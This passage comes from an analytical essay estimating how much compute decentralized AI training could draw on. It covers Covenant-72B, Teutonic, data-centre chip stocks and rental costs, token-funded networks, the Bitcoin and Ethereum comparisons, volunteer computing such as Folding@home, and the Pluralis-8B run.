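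tokens per peer per round = 30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 11.8 million

FLOP per peer per round = 6 × 72 billion × 11.8 million ≈ 5.1e18

network speed = 16.9 × 5.1e18 / 1,270 ≈ 7e16 FLOP/s

Each peer therefore delivered about 4e15 useful FLOP/s. Eight B200s are rated at a combined speed of about 1.8e16 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so utilization was 22%, which is low for a data centre but not unusual.

Epoch AI used a speed of 9e17 FLOP/s for this same network, about 13 times as fast, when it found a 300-fold gap between decentralized networks and a frontier data centre.

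The figure of 9e17 FLOP/s must be too high, because at that speed Covenant-72B would have finished in about six days. It started in September, and reports of its completion appeared in early 2026. If pretraining took until the end of February, the average speed over those five and a half months was about 3e16 FLOP/s, far below 9e17. That average is also half of what the settings imply, perhaps because of the validator failures and synchronization problems that Covenant AI reported early in the run.

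Other numbers in the same Epoch AI article also fit a lower speed. The article estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times. The 30 comes from a comparison with Folding@home, a volunteer computing project that peaked at 2.43e18 FLOP/s, and the 3,000 from a comparison with a gigawatt-scale site like the one listed at 3e20 FLOP/s. Dividing these speeds by 9e17 FLOP/s gives growth of about 3 to 300 times, while dividing them by 9e16 FLOP/s gives 27 to 3,300 times, which is close to the published range.

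The 9e17 FLOP/s figure may therefore be an exponent error for 9e16, which at Covenant's settings corresponds to about 22 peers, close to the "20+" that Covenant AI was advertising at the time. Or someone may have used the chips' rated speed without allowing for utilization, since 25 peers with eight B200s each have a combined 8-bit rating of about 9e17. Both explanations are guesses. Epoch AI's article still contained the figure in June 2026, with no correction and no explanation of how it was measured.

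With a network speed of 7e16, the data centre in Epoch AI's comparison was about 4,000 times faster rather than 300, or about 2,000 times faster if both sides trained at 16 bits. Most of that gap exists because the data centre had more chips.

### What came after Covenant-72B

No larger decentralized run seems to have finished by October 2026. The most ambitious plan came from Subnet 3, after its original team had left. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, quit Bittensor on 10 April 2026 and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling a network that was supposed to be decentralized. This account comes from *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, so the details deserve some caution.

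Steeves replaced Templar with a new system called Teutonic. TAO Daily quoted his promise to "train 1 Trillion" parameters, and BlockEden.xyz gave the target date as mid-to-late May, which left roughly four weeks. A dense model of that size would need 6.6e24 FLOP to process as many tokens as Covenant-72B. A network running at 7e16 FLOP/s would take three years to do that. Finishing in four weeks would have required a network about 40 times faster, which is faster than Folding@home at its peak.

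The trillion-parameter model has not appeared. Teutonic started in April from a model with 0.9 billion parameters, and TAO Daily later reported work on one with 24 billion. The model Teutonic had released by August was smaller than INTELLECT-1, with 8.6 billion parameters according to its public description, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

Teutonic-I also came from a different process, a contest in which each participant took the current best version of the model, trained it further on their own hardware rather than pooling machines, and submitted the result as a challenger. If the challenger predicted held-back text better by a set margin, it became the new best version. Between 2 June and 10 August 2026 the contest ran 2,163 of these comparisons, and the challenger won 203 of them.

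This makes the run's compute very hard to estimate. Participants chose their own hardware, data and training time, and the organisers published no total. The compute used to train losing challengers also adds nothing to the final model. To match Covenant-72B's compute, the winning versions alone would have had to train on about 9 trillion tokens in 70 days, which would take a network as fast as Covenant's running continuously. That can't be ruled out, but there is no evidence for it.

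Teutonic-I's reported scores are high, including 75.3 on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B's. But nobody has independently reproduced them, and dendriteholdings does not identify the training data or document checking it for test questions. Contestants were also free to train on text written by stronger models, which can raise scores without much pretraining. The result is interesting as a way of organising work among strangers, but it is almost no help in estimating the size of the compute pool.

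Subnet 3's next model is supposed to have about 110 billion parameters. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* reports that only about 7.3 billion of them are active for each token, and that the published version had random weights because pretraining hadn't begun. The model would have to process about 11 trillion tokens to equal Covenant-72B's training compute, so comparing the two by parameter count would again give the wrong answer.

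0G Labs' retraining of DiLoCoX-107B could still become a bigger run than Covenant-72B. The company said in March 2026 that it had begun the retraining in public and intended to release everything. In August its website still listed the model as unavailable. Training on a trillion tokens would take about 6.4e23 FLOP, a third more than Covenant-72B used, but 0G Labs has not announced a token target.

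### How fast decentralized runs are growing

Epoch AI derives its figure of twentyfold yearly growth from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. The yearly rate is sensitive to the dates used: it is 20x if the increase took about four and a half years, but 14x if it took five.

The larger problem is that the trend starts from a very small amount of compute. Dividing 6e23 FLOP by 600,000 gives a starting point of about 1e18 FLOP, which a single H100 at 30% utilization could do in under an hour. Researchers in 2020 were testing whether the idea worked at all. Moving from such tests to serious training runs produces a huge one-time increase in compute.

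A volunteer project from 2021 shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on the starting run. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that volunteers completed the run in 22 days on consumer hardware, and that it would have taken more than three months on a standard server with eight V100 GPUs. Such a server has about the rated speed of one H100, so at 30% utilization the run would have needed around 2e21 FLOP. Growth from there to Covenant-72B is only about 3x a year. Small models often leave chips mostly idle, so the run may have used much less compute than this. But even if it used a hundred times less, growth would have been about 8x a year.

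Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and finished about 15 months later, which is growth of roughly 5x a year. Frontier training compute grows at about the same rate, so the gap between decentralized and frontier runs would never close if both rates held. This estimate rests on only two runs, and a different sponsor or a few months' delay would have changed it considerably.

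Only part of the eightfold increase came from more hardware. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s, and Covenant-72B averaged around 300 H100-equivalents, so the hardware grew less than threefold. The rest must have come from training for longer or keeping the machines busier. Covenant-72B ran for up to five and a half months, and extending a run beyond that soon stops being worthwhile, as it does for the leading developers, so future growth will have to come mostly from more chips.

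The compute record for decentralized training grew about 3x a year from INTELLECT-1 to October 2026, well below the earlier trend of twentyfold a year. If the earlier trend had continued, the record in October 2026 would be about 1.5e25 FLOP, some 30 times what Covenant-72B used. Pluralis-8B, the largest run since Covenant-72B with a known total, used half as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

That could change quickly, because the runs so far have been small. Pluralis chose to admit only about 60 contributors at a time and to exclude nearly all data-centre GPUs. Covenant-72B used only about 135 chips in an average round, so one owner lending 2,000 B200s could raise the record more than tenfold in a run of the same length.

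## Data-centre chips outside the leading developers, and the cost of hiring them

At the end of 2025, data centres were running 6 million to 10 million H100-equivalents that the five best-resourced AI developers did not use. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take about 190,000 of them, or 2% to 3%. Covenant-72B used about 300, or roughly one in every 20,000 to 30,000.

So enough hardware exists for a frontier-level pool, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of it is free for months at a time. Owners with spare chips can usually find a paying customer.

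### How many chips exist

In its December 2025 essay on decentralized training, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI compute at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. In its May 2026 essay on who uses that compute, it put the stock at roughly 20 million for the end of 2025, almost the same date as the first estimate.

The difference probably comes from which quarter's sales were counted. According to the May essay, chipmakers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025, which is close to the December figure. The stock tripled during 2025, so one more quarter adds millions. The December count also covers only Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, whereas Epoch AI's sales database includes AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a total of more than 15 million, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. Both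 fit the same growing stock, counted at slightly different dates.

Not all of the 20 million were operating. A chipmaker usually records a sale when the hardware reaches its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Someone then has to build the server, ship it and connect it in a data centre that has power. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. Epoch AI therefore estimates that about 16 million were operating at the end of 2025 if chips start operating one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

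According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total 8-bit computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6x in a year. The Russian technology site ixbt.com explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that this compares all chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026. Sales had reached about 12 million by the earlier date, which implies about 31 million by the later one. Assuming the same delays as before, between 25 million and 31 million were probably running by the end of September 2026. These estimates are calculated from rounded figures, not taken from a published total.

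The stock is still growing fast, but more slowly than it did at first. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023. Even so, Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about four times the computing power of the largest single site at the end of 2025.

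All of these totals are uncertain by about 1.5x in either direction. Epoch AI estimates them from company revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. It does not subtract retired chips, but this matters little because most of the stock is chips from the last two years.

### Who uses them and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI division and xAI were each using in December 2025. The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's operating compute if the total was 16 million and 51% if it was 12 million. That leaves about 10 million or 6 million for everyone else. Uncertainty in the individual estimates widens this range, since DeepMind's figure alone could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

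The data-centre chips outside the leading developers are already in use. They run smaller developers' language models and open models that anyone can download and offer as a service. Other likely uses are image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the systems that select advertisements and posts for social networks.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so ownership looks quite different from use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter.

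Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This figure excludes chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI later estimated these at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China.

About 4 million H100-equivalents remain after excluding the five American giants, the official Chinese holdings and xAI. Most of them probably belong to "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of data centres, and there are dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Epoch AI also lists companies that buy chips for their own models, scientific institutions such as the American national laboratories, and "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term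 for purchases supported by governments outside the United States. These purchases made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though the owners are mostly companies, some of them neoclouds.

For decentralized training, these 4 million matter more than the 6 to 10 million that the leading developers don't use. A project that hired 190,000 chips from Amazon would probably get them in large connected clusters. It could then train on them in the ordinary way and would have no reason to accept the slow links and complicated software of a decentralized run. Decentralized methods become useful when many owners each hold a small number of chips, and chips held this way have been a shrinking share of the world's stock.

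Smaller owners also may not be free to take part in decentralized training, because large companies may already be using their chips. CoreWeave supplies OpenAI and has signed a deal with Meta, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers.

The leading developers may also take a much larger share of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic reach around 80% of it within five years. Everyone else's compute would still grow about fiftyfold, but it would go from four times the two companies' combined compute to a quarter of it or less. The largest training runs tend to grow with the leading developers' compute, so a project that could hire a fixed share of the outside chips would fall steadily further behind.

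### How much of it is idle

Epoch AI's December essay suggests that a significant fraction of the world's compute could be idle for long periods and therefore available for decentralized training. The essay does not measure that fraction, and other sources' figures for "utilization" or "idle time" measure different things.

Some chips are idle because they haven't been installed yet. At the end of 2025, the compute sold exceeded the compute operating by 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents, far more than any training run uses. Chips in a warehouse, or in a rack still without electricity, can't join a training run.

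Electricity use gives a rough idea of how busy installed chips are. Large AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, and Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to idle time and maintenance. The shortfall doesn't measure the share of chips that are free, because builders size a site for hot summer days, when the cooling equipment works hardest, and at other times part of the capacity goes unused even if every chip is busy. A chip running a job also draws less than its maximum power while it waits for data from memory.

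ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a much lower figure, assuming that only 10–30% of China's installed chips are operating at a given moment. It estimates that chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services would need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running without a break. ChinaTalk assumes that chips serving users are busy only about 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to about 431,000. Training adds another 128,000, for a total of around 558,000. ChinaTalk then divides by 20% to allow for chips in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not fully online, which gives an installed stock of 2.8 million.

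If this were right, only about an eighth of the fleet's chip-time would go into useful work, and China would have a great deal of spare compute. But the 20% is an assumption based on conversations with people in the field. With 10% the same method gives 5.6 million chips, and with 30% it gives 1.9 million. A separate count of China's supply by a colleague at ChinaTalk reached 2.7 million, which is close to the result with 20%. This supports the 20% only a little, because the estimate of workloads is itself largely guesswork, as its author admits. The 20% also counts chips in transit as idle, so even an accurate figure would overstate what a training project could borrow.

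How long a chip stays idle matters as much as how often. Two data centres can both be 70% busy on average, one because three in ten chips sit idle for months and the other because every chip is idle for seven hours a night. The idle chips in the first would be almost as useful to a training run as new ones. In the second, each machine would have to download the current version of the model every evening before it could contribute. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits, so downloading it at 1 gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. Faster links between data centres would shorten this, but short idle periods become less useful as models grow.

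Operators also deliberately keep some machines idle to replace broken ones and handle sudden surges in demand, and they need these spares back within minutes. Google DeepMind's experiments with chips that join for part of a run suggest that large developers can fill such gaps with their own training. They would not have to let outsiders' software into their data centres.

None of these sources therefore shows how many chips an outsider could use for a hundred days. A survey of owners or a large standing offer to rent their free chips might show this. The nearest substitute is the rental market, where owners can already offer spare chips.

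### What hiring them would cost

The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If large numbers of chips had been sitting unwanted, prices should have fallen as their owners competed for customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Higher prices mean that an owner with free capacity gives up more by lending it cheaply, though they don't prove that every chip is in use.

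xAI's decision to rent out Colossus 1, its older data centre in Memphis, is the most telling single case. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run the size of Grok 4. When xAI no longer needed it for its own models, Anthropic took the whole site, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. One of the largest blocks of compute to become available in 2026 thus went straight from one leading developer to another.

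The bill for a training run follows from the hardware formula:

rental bill = training compute / (rated speed × utilization × 3,600 seconds) × price per hour

For 5e26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, an H100 running at 16 bits and 40% utilization would need

5e26 / (1e15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 350 million hours

The price is harder to estimate, because the terms of large contracts are mostly private. One way is to divide OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025, $16 billion, by the compute it used. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled that year, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If it grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 900,000 and provided 7.9 billion chip-hours over the year, so OpenAI paid about $2 per chip-hour. A 30% rise brings that to about $2.60 in 2026.

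The Colossus deal gives an upper figure of $5.70 an hour, calculated by dividing $15 billion by a year's use of Colossus 1 alone. The true rate must be lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

| Training compute | H100-hours at 40% utilization | At $2.00 | At $2.60 | At $5.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 7 million | $14 million | $18 million | $40 million |
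| 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 350 million | $0.7 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 3e27 FLOP (plausible target in late 2026) | 2.1 billion | $4.2 billion | $5.4 billion | $12 billion |

Renting the chips for a run that matched Grok 4 would therefore cost around $1 billion, and matching the leaders' current scale would cost several times as much. Training at 8 bits would halve these costs, while utilization of 22%, as in Covenant-72B, would nearly double them. These figures exclude failed experiments and staff. A run at the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP would be much cheaper, and a well-funded start-up could afford it.

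The cost of building data centres limits how far rental prices can fall. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt to build and equip. With about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that comes to around $33,000 each, or close to $1 per hour over a four-year working life, before electricity. Owners who need to recover their investment won't accept much less than that for long, though newer chips will gradually lower the cost.

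The owner of an idle chip might accept far less, since they have already paid for it, but running it still costs money for electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and the equipment around it roughly doubles that, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour. Even if owners lent every chip for free, a run the size of Grok 4 would need about $40 million of electricity.

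A decentralized project may struggle to get a price between these two by hiring small lots of chips. Leading developers prefer large connected clusters for training, which should make a few dozen chips in each of many buildings cheaper. But small lots work well for inference, because a handful of chips can answer users' questions without exchanging data with any other site. Demand for inference exceeds supply, so the project would have to compete for even scattered chips.

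Older chips are a better prospect. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that, in Epoch AI's model, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can serve eight times as many AI agents as an H200 from the previous generation. Its lead in raw 8-bit speed is much smaller, so older chips may lose their value for inference faster than their value for training. In a test with one large open model, however, the GB300 reached only about half its predicted inference throughput, so its real advantage in inference may be smaller. A glut of old H100s and H200s could make decentralized training much cheaper, but the price rises of 2026 suggest that it hadn't yet begun.

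### Paying in tokens

Bittensor paid Covenant-72B's participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, rather than dollars. This lets a project attract hardware without first raising the money to hire it. The network creates new tokens every day and divides them among its subnets, where validators' scores determine how much each participant earns. Existing TAO holders bear the cost, because every new token slightly dilutes the value of theirs.

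Bittensor's total budget is modest by the standards of frontier training. Noda puts it at about $360 million a year in *Bittensor's On-Chain DeepSeek Moment*, a post on BlockEden.xyz's blog whose figures need independent confirmation. If they are right, the network could rent about 140 million GPU-hours at $2.60 an hour by spending its entire budget and leaving nothing for the other subnets. At 40% utilization, that would allow a training run of 2e26 FLOP, less than half the estimate for Grok 4.

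In practice the budget supports 128 subnets. An equal share would be about $2.8 million a year, part of which goes to validators and the subnet's owner. How much Subnet 3 paid for Covenant-72B is uncertain. The machines whose work the validator merged supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalent hours, which would have cost roughly $2.5 million to $3 million at market rates. The run lasted less than half a year, so either Subnet 3 received well above an average share or participants accepted less than the market price, perhaps hoping the token would rise.

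Since late 2025, a subnet's income has depended on whether investors are putting TAO into it or taking TAO out. A subnet that loses more TAO than it gains receives no new tokens. Public excitement about a model can therefore bring in more hardware, and TAO rose above $340 after Covenant-72B was finished. But excitement can fade during a run that needs the same machines for months. The network's rules also halve the supply of new tokens from time to time, which shrinks the budget unless the price of TAO rises to match.

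Low prices on Bittensor can also reflect token subsidies rather than cheap hardware. Chutes, a subnet that sells inference, claims to be 85% cheaper than ordinary cloud companies. Without its token subsidy, it would cost 1.6 to 3.5 times as much as those companies, according to an analysis that Noda cites.

When Covenant AI left in April 2026, Sam Dare said that Jacob Steeves had suspended payments to its subnets, shut down parts of their infrastructure without consultation and sold large amounts of TAO during the dispute. Steeves did not directly rebut the accusations, but announced a plan to make control of a subnet depend less on any one person, including himself. If the accusations are accurate, one person could cut off pay to everyone contributing hardware.

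The TAO token also fell from $332 to $254 within hours. A chip owner who is paid in TAO but pays for electricity in dollars would have lost 23% of the value of any unsold earnings. Larger owners can avoid this risk by renting their chips out for dollars, so they would probably want a premium to accept tokens.

### What Bitcoin and Ethereum suggest

Supporters of token payment can cite a much larger precedent in Bitcoin mining. People around the world have bought and run mining machines because the network pays them to, without any company coordinating them. Epoch AI uses this as one indication of how large a decentralized training network might become.

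The mining company IREN said that it costs $30 million to build one exahash per second of capacity, which is 10¹⁸ guesses per second at the puzzle that earns new bitcoin. The whole Bitcoin network made about 943 times as many guesses at the time of the comparison, so rebuilding it would cost about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could carry out a training run of around 3e27 FLOP, close to the plausible target for late 2026.

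The arithmetic is correct, and $30 billion per gigawatt matches Epoch AI's separate estimates of data-centre costs. But the comparison only covers money. Bitcoin mining chips can only do the calculation that the puzzle requires, so they can't be used to train a model. The $30 billion is also the cost of rebuying the whole network with new machines, not money that anyone could withdraw and spend on GPUs. And the 3e27 FLOP estimate is for one efficient site with fast internal connections. If thousands of people spent the same money on separate machines, they would get a smaller amount of useful training.

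Matching miners' income is the larger difficulty. Bitcoin miners received about 450 new coins a day at the end of 2025, worth around $15 billion a year at $90,000 each. Bittensor's budget is about a fortieth of that, and it has 128 subnets to support. To attract hardware on Bitcoin's scale, a training network would need either a token that investors valued almost as highly or customers who paid for its models. Mining is also much easier to organise than training, in which machines depend on one another's work. Each mining machine makes its guesses alone, and anyone can check a winning guess almost instantly.

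Bitcoin miners do have the access to electricity that AI developers want. IREN's cost estimate assumes 15 megawatts for each exahash per second, so the whole network would draw about 14 gigawatts even if every machine were that efficient. That is many times the power of the largest AI data centre. But converting those sites to AI would take hundreds of billions of dollars of new chips, and their owners can choose their tenants. IREN has moved into AI and signed a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft.

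Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, is a closer parallel because its miners mostly used graphics cards, which can train models. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and the owners of millions of cards lost their main source of mining income almost at once. If idle hardware were enough to create a decentralized training network, this should have been an ideal time for one to form. Some miners moved to smaller currencies, which could not pay them all, and many sold their cards. Decentralized training runs stayed tiny for the next two years.

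Part of the reason was technical. A typical mining card had only 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory, and miners often attached each one to its computer through a very slow connection, because mining moves hardly any data. Training methods in 2022 could not have made much use of such machines, though those of 2026 might do better.

CoreWeave began as an Ethereum mining company and started renting out GPUs some years before Ethereum mining ended. It then grew by filling large data centres with new Nvidia chips. It has done more for AI training than any other former miner, and it now supplies OpenAI with computing power.

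## Home computers and volunteers

Home computers could probably give one decentralized run about as much compute as Covenant-72B used. This estimate is the middle of a range from about 2e22 to 8e25 FLOP over 100 days. Even the top of the range is less than a sixth of Grok 4's training compute, and about a fortieth of what a plausible frontier run would use in late 2026.

The range is wide because most inputs are guesses. Surveys show roughly which graphics cards gamers own, and Pluralis-8B shows how well volunteers' machines can train a model. Nobody has measured how many owners would join a large run or how long they would stay.

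### Gaming PCs and their rated speed

Most of the privately owned chips that can train a language model are gaming graphics cards. The best evidence about them comes from Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, which surveys its users' hardware every month. Steam publishes only percentages, so estimating the number of gaming PCs also requires a count of users. Valve, which runs Steam, reported 132 million monthly users for 2021. A range of 100 million to 200 million gaming PCs allows for growth since then, users who share a machine, and players who don't use Steam.

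Most of these PCs are modest. IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November 2026 survey, lists Nvidia's RTX 5070 as the most common graphics card, with 3.68% of users, and gives the RTX 3060 3.57%. By Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 3060 performs about 2.5e13 16-bit operations per second, a fortieth of an H100's rated speed, and an RTX 5070 performs about 6e13, a sixteenth. Many other PCs have slower laptop chips or no separate graphics card.

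If the average PC runs at 2e13 to 5e13 FLOP/s, the whole stock equals 2 million to 10 million H100s. A middle estimate of 140 million PCs at 3e13 FLOP/s gives about 4 million. So the world's gaming PCs together probably have less computing power than the data-centre chips that the five leading developers were not using at the end of 2025.

The home share is also shrinking. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) argues that players are updating their software but keeping their old hardware because shortages have made components very expensive. In October 2026 the most common card was still the RTX 3060, which went on sale in 2021. HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* (2025) reports that 2.23% of users had the newer RTX 5070 in November 2025. That share rose by about 1.5 percentage points over the following year, while the total capacity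 of data-centre AI chips grew 2.6x in a similar period.

Home hardware used to compare better. In the 2020 paper *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev observed that a hundred thousand $2,500 desktops had far more raw computing power than a server cluster for the same $250 million. But they wrote that ordinary training methods could not use that power efficiently.

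The price advantage has since more or less disappeared. A hundred thousand PCs with an RTX 5070 each would have the rated speed of about 6,000 H100s. The same $250 million would buy about 7,500 H100-equivalents in a new data centre, at around $33,000 each, including the building and the fast connections between chips. This comparison matters to anyone who hopes that people will buy new cards to take part, but not to a project that borrows PCs volunteers have already paid for.

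### What volunteers pay for electricity

Volunteers who lend their PCs for free still pay for the electricity. They pay much more per unit of compute than a data centre does, because gaming cards do fewer operations per watt and households pay more per kilowatt-hour.

The table compares the electricity needed to supply one H100-equivalent for one hour. The PC figures include an assumed 100 to 125 watts for parts other than the graphics card. As before, the H100's power includes cooling and other equipment. A price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour is roughly the American household average, and 30 cents is common in Europe.

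| Hardware | Machines per H100-equivalent | Power | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in a data centre | 1 | 1.4 kW | $0.11 at 8 cents |
| PC with an RTX 5090 | 5 | 3.3 kW | $0.57 at 17 cents, $1.00 at 30 cents |
| PC with an RTX 5070 | 16 | 5.7 kW | $0.96 at 17 cents, $1.70 at 30 cents |
| PC with an RTX 3060 | 39 | 10.6 kW | $1.80 at 17 cents, $3.20 at 30 cents |

Even with the RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, volunteers pay five to nine times as much for electricity as a data centre does for the same amount of computing. With RTX 3060s and European electricity prices, matching the output of one H100 would cost more in electricity than renting the H100 at $2.00 to $2.60 an hour, so these volunteers would help the project more by donating the money instead.

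Owners can reduce their electricity bill by capping a card's power, which slows it only a little. In winter, the card's heat also replaces some of their normal heating. If the PC would have been on anyway, training adds only the extra power to the bill.

The electricity is affordable for one person. A PC with an RTX 5090 running for 100 days would use about 1,700 kilowatt-hours, which costs around $290 at the American price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour and $500 at the European price. But for a training run the size of Grok 4's, at 20% utilization, the volunteers' electricity would cost about $400 million even at the American price, roughly ten times the data-centre bill.

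### Folding@home and BOINC

Many people have run computations at their own expense for a cause they cared about. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, asks volunteers to run pieces of the calculation on their own computers. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, the project began simulating the virus's proteins, and more than 700,000 people took part. Its speed peaked that April at 2.43e18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined, according to Epoch AI.

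Epoch AI multiplies that speed by 100 days to get a training run of about 2e25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's. The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if the network stays at its peak speed for more than three months and every operation counts as useful training work.

Folding@home probably would not have held its peak speed for 100 days or turned all of that speed into training work. If its speed had halved every month after the peak, 100 days would have given about 8e24 FLOP. The Pluralis-8B run used 24% of its chips' rated speed, and at that rate the total would fall to about 2e24 FLOP. The second deduction may be too large, because Folding@home's figure is an estimate of its working speed rather than the sum of its chips' rated speeds. After both deductions, the run would still be four times the size of Covenant-72B, though well below the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

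At its peak, Folding@home had the rated speed of only about 2,400 H100s, fewer than a hundredth of the chips at one leading site. This compares Folding@home's mostly 32-bit arithmetic with an H100's 16-bit speed. An H100 is far slower at ordinary 32-bit work, and by that measure the network matched about 36,000 of them. The volunteers' cards could also have gained some speed from 16-bit training, but many cards of 2020 lacked the matrix circuits needed for a large gain.

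Folding@home lost well over 90% of its peak speed within a few years of the surge. In late 2021, BOINC, a platform that hosts many volunteer science projects, delivered about 2e16 FLOP/s from around 136,000 active computers, less than a hundredth of Folding@home's peak.

A training run can only use machines that are connected at the same time, so the number of computers that joined a volunteer project over its lifetime can be misleading. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life and later ran on BOINC, drew on more than 5 million volunteer computers, according to Gensyn, a company that builds software for decentralized AI. Those computers joined over some two decades.

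Folding@home also gave volunteers' computers a much easier job. It could send each one a separate simulation and wait hours or days for the result, so an old laptop with a poor connection was still useful. It averaged only about 3.5e12 FLOP/s per volunteer, a seventh of an RTX 3060's rated speed at 16 bits. Most of those computers could not have joined the one large training run that has since tested volunteers' graphics cards.

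### Pluralis-8B as a test

Pluralis Research ran that test over 40 days in May and June 2026, using 3.08e22 FLOP to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. It had set its learning rate schedule for about 1.3 trillion tokens, which would have taken a little over 100 days at the same pace.

Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages, each a group of consecutive layers. Every GPU held one stage, so no participant needed a card large enough for the whole model. Coordinating programs, which needed no GPU, passed each piece of text from stage to stage and then back. Compression cut the data sent between stages a hundredfold. GPUs holding the same stage averaged a small part of their parameters at regular intervals.

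Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first stage on 8 of its own machines and the last on 16, and it ran another 4 in each middle stage. Only Pluralis machines did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run depended on these machines and so was not fully decentralized.

#### How much the contributors supplied

Pluralis admitted about 60 contributors at a time, and 330 contributor machines took part over the whole run. With Pluralis's own 44 machines, the network had about 105 GPUs at once. Their combined rated speed was 4.0e16 FLOP/s, or 40 H100-equivalents.

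Less than half of that seems to have come from contributors. The 24 Pluralis machines in the first and last stages were each rated at about 5e14 FLOP/s. If Pluralis used the same kind of card in the middle stages, its 44 machines supplied 56% of the total. In that case, the 60 or so contributors supplied about 18 H100-equivalents, a little more than two standard eight-H100 servers.

The machines still worked well together. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could have performed. This was 63% of the efficiency of a comparable run on H100s in a data centre. The measure includes only GPUs, not the 745 coordinating programs the run also needed.

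Utilization was 36% to 39% in the stages that Pluralis ran alone but only about 20% in the middle stages. Avraham and colleagues gave the middle stages more machines than they needed so that the run would not slow down when contributors left. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the network's speed dropped noticeably only twice, once because a middle stage lost many machines at once.

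Pluralis-8B predicted text almost as well as a model that Avraham and colleagues trained in a data centre with the same compression. They trained the data-centre model for only 27,000 updates, compared with 60,000 for Pluralis-8B, so the comparison covers less than half the run.

#### Were these home computers?

To join, a machine needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis excluded every data-centre GPU except the L40S because it wanted to test the system on small GPUs with ordinary internet connections.

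The typical contributor's machine still had far more RAM than a home PC. Half of the machines had at least 504 GB, while an ordinary desktop board takes 256 GB at most. In Steam's November 2026 survey, 79% of PCs had either 16 or 32 GB. Many contributors were therefore probably using servers, perhaps rented ones. Someone who rents one GPU in a large shared server may see the whole server's RAM, so contributors did not necessarily control half a terabyte each.

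Of all the machines that took part, 55% had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090). But by late June, only about 40% of those connected at any one time did, and the L40S had become the most common card. Most of the other machines had professional workstation cards, which cost several times as much. Pluralis-8B therefore shows that scattered single GPUs can train a model over the internet, but it is weaker evidence that gamers' own PCs can do it.

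#### How many people wanted to join

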